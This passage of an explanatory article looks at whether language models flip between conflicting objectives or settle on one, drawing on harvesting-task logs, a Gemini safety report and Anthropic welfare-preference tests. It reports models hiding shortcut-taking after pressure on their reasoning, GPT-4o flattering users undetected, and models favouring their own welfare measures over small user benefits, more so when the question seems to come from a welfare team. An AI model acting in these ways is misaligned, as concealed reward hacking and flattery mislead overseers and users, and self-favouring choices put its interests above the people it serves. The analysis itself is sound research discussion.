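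A third task, harvesting a stock of food that regrows, produced real flipping. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini fell into a cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and then 4 units, and kept repeating it even when the stock was at its maximum of 20. Under the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing a full stock. A steady harvest would also have avoided the small penalty for fluctuations, so a trade-off between the two scores does not explain the cycle.

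No training took place in these experiments, so they can't show what a conflict between training rewards does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose hypothesise that the cause may lie in earlier training, because adding rewards linearly often favours maximising a single objective. They also suggest that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions, which fits the published logs better. Additions of 15, 20, 25 and 30 units look like the continuation of a number sequence, and so does the repeated 2, 3, 4. The tasks can be done without the action history, so removing it from the prompt would be a simple test of this explanation.

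The study also gives little idea of how common the failures are, because it presents selected examples and no overall failure rates. Some attempts succeeded from start to finish. Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so current models may do much better.

### Flipping compared with one signal winning

In most of these cases, one signal dominated and the behaviour then stayed much the same. The dominant signal was approval in GPT-4o, harmlessness in the early assistants, and usually a single quantity in the management tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model mentioned shortcuts less often, while signs that it was taking them became more common.

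Flipping occurred in the thrashing transcripts and the harvesting cycle, but both can be explained without two conflicting rewards. Even the Opus 4.6 transcript ended on 48, the answer that training had rewarded. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and they are not a random sample. Outbursts in capital letters are easy to notice, whereas OpenAI's tests failed to catch a model that consistently flattered users. Counting known cases therefore probably understates how often one objective wins quietly, relative to flipping.

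Developers can measure how often a model flips between answers by asking it the same question many times. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked several models to choose between a measure meant to improve the model's own welfare and a benefit to people, such as saving a user a few hours. It asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and counted how often an answer differed from the model's usual choice. The rate was below 24% for every model and 8% for Mythos Preview.

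The questioner's apparent identity made a larger difference. Opus 4.6 preferred the welfare measure to a minor benefit for a user 47% of the time when the question was neutral, and 80% of the time when it appeared to come from Anthropic's model welfare team. That shift is erratic only if the questioner's identity should make no difference. These questions also concern stated preferences, so the results don't measure how training rewards affect consistency. To measure that, a developer would need to repeat prompts on which helpfulness and safety conflict, and compare models trained with both rewards to models trained with only one.
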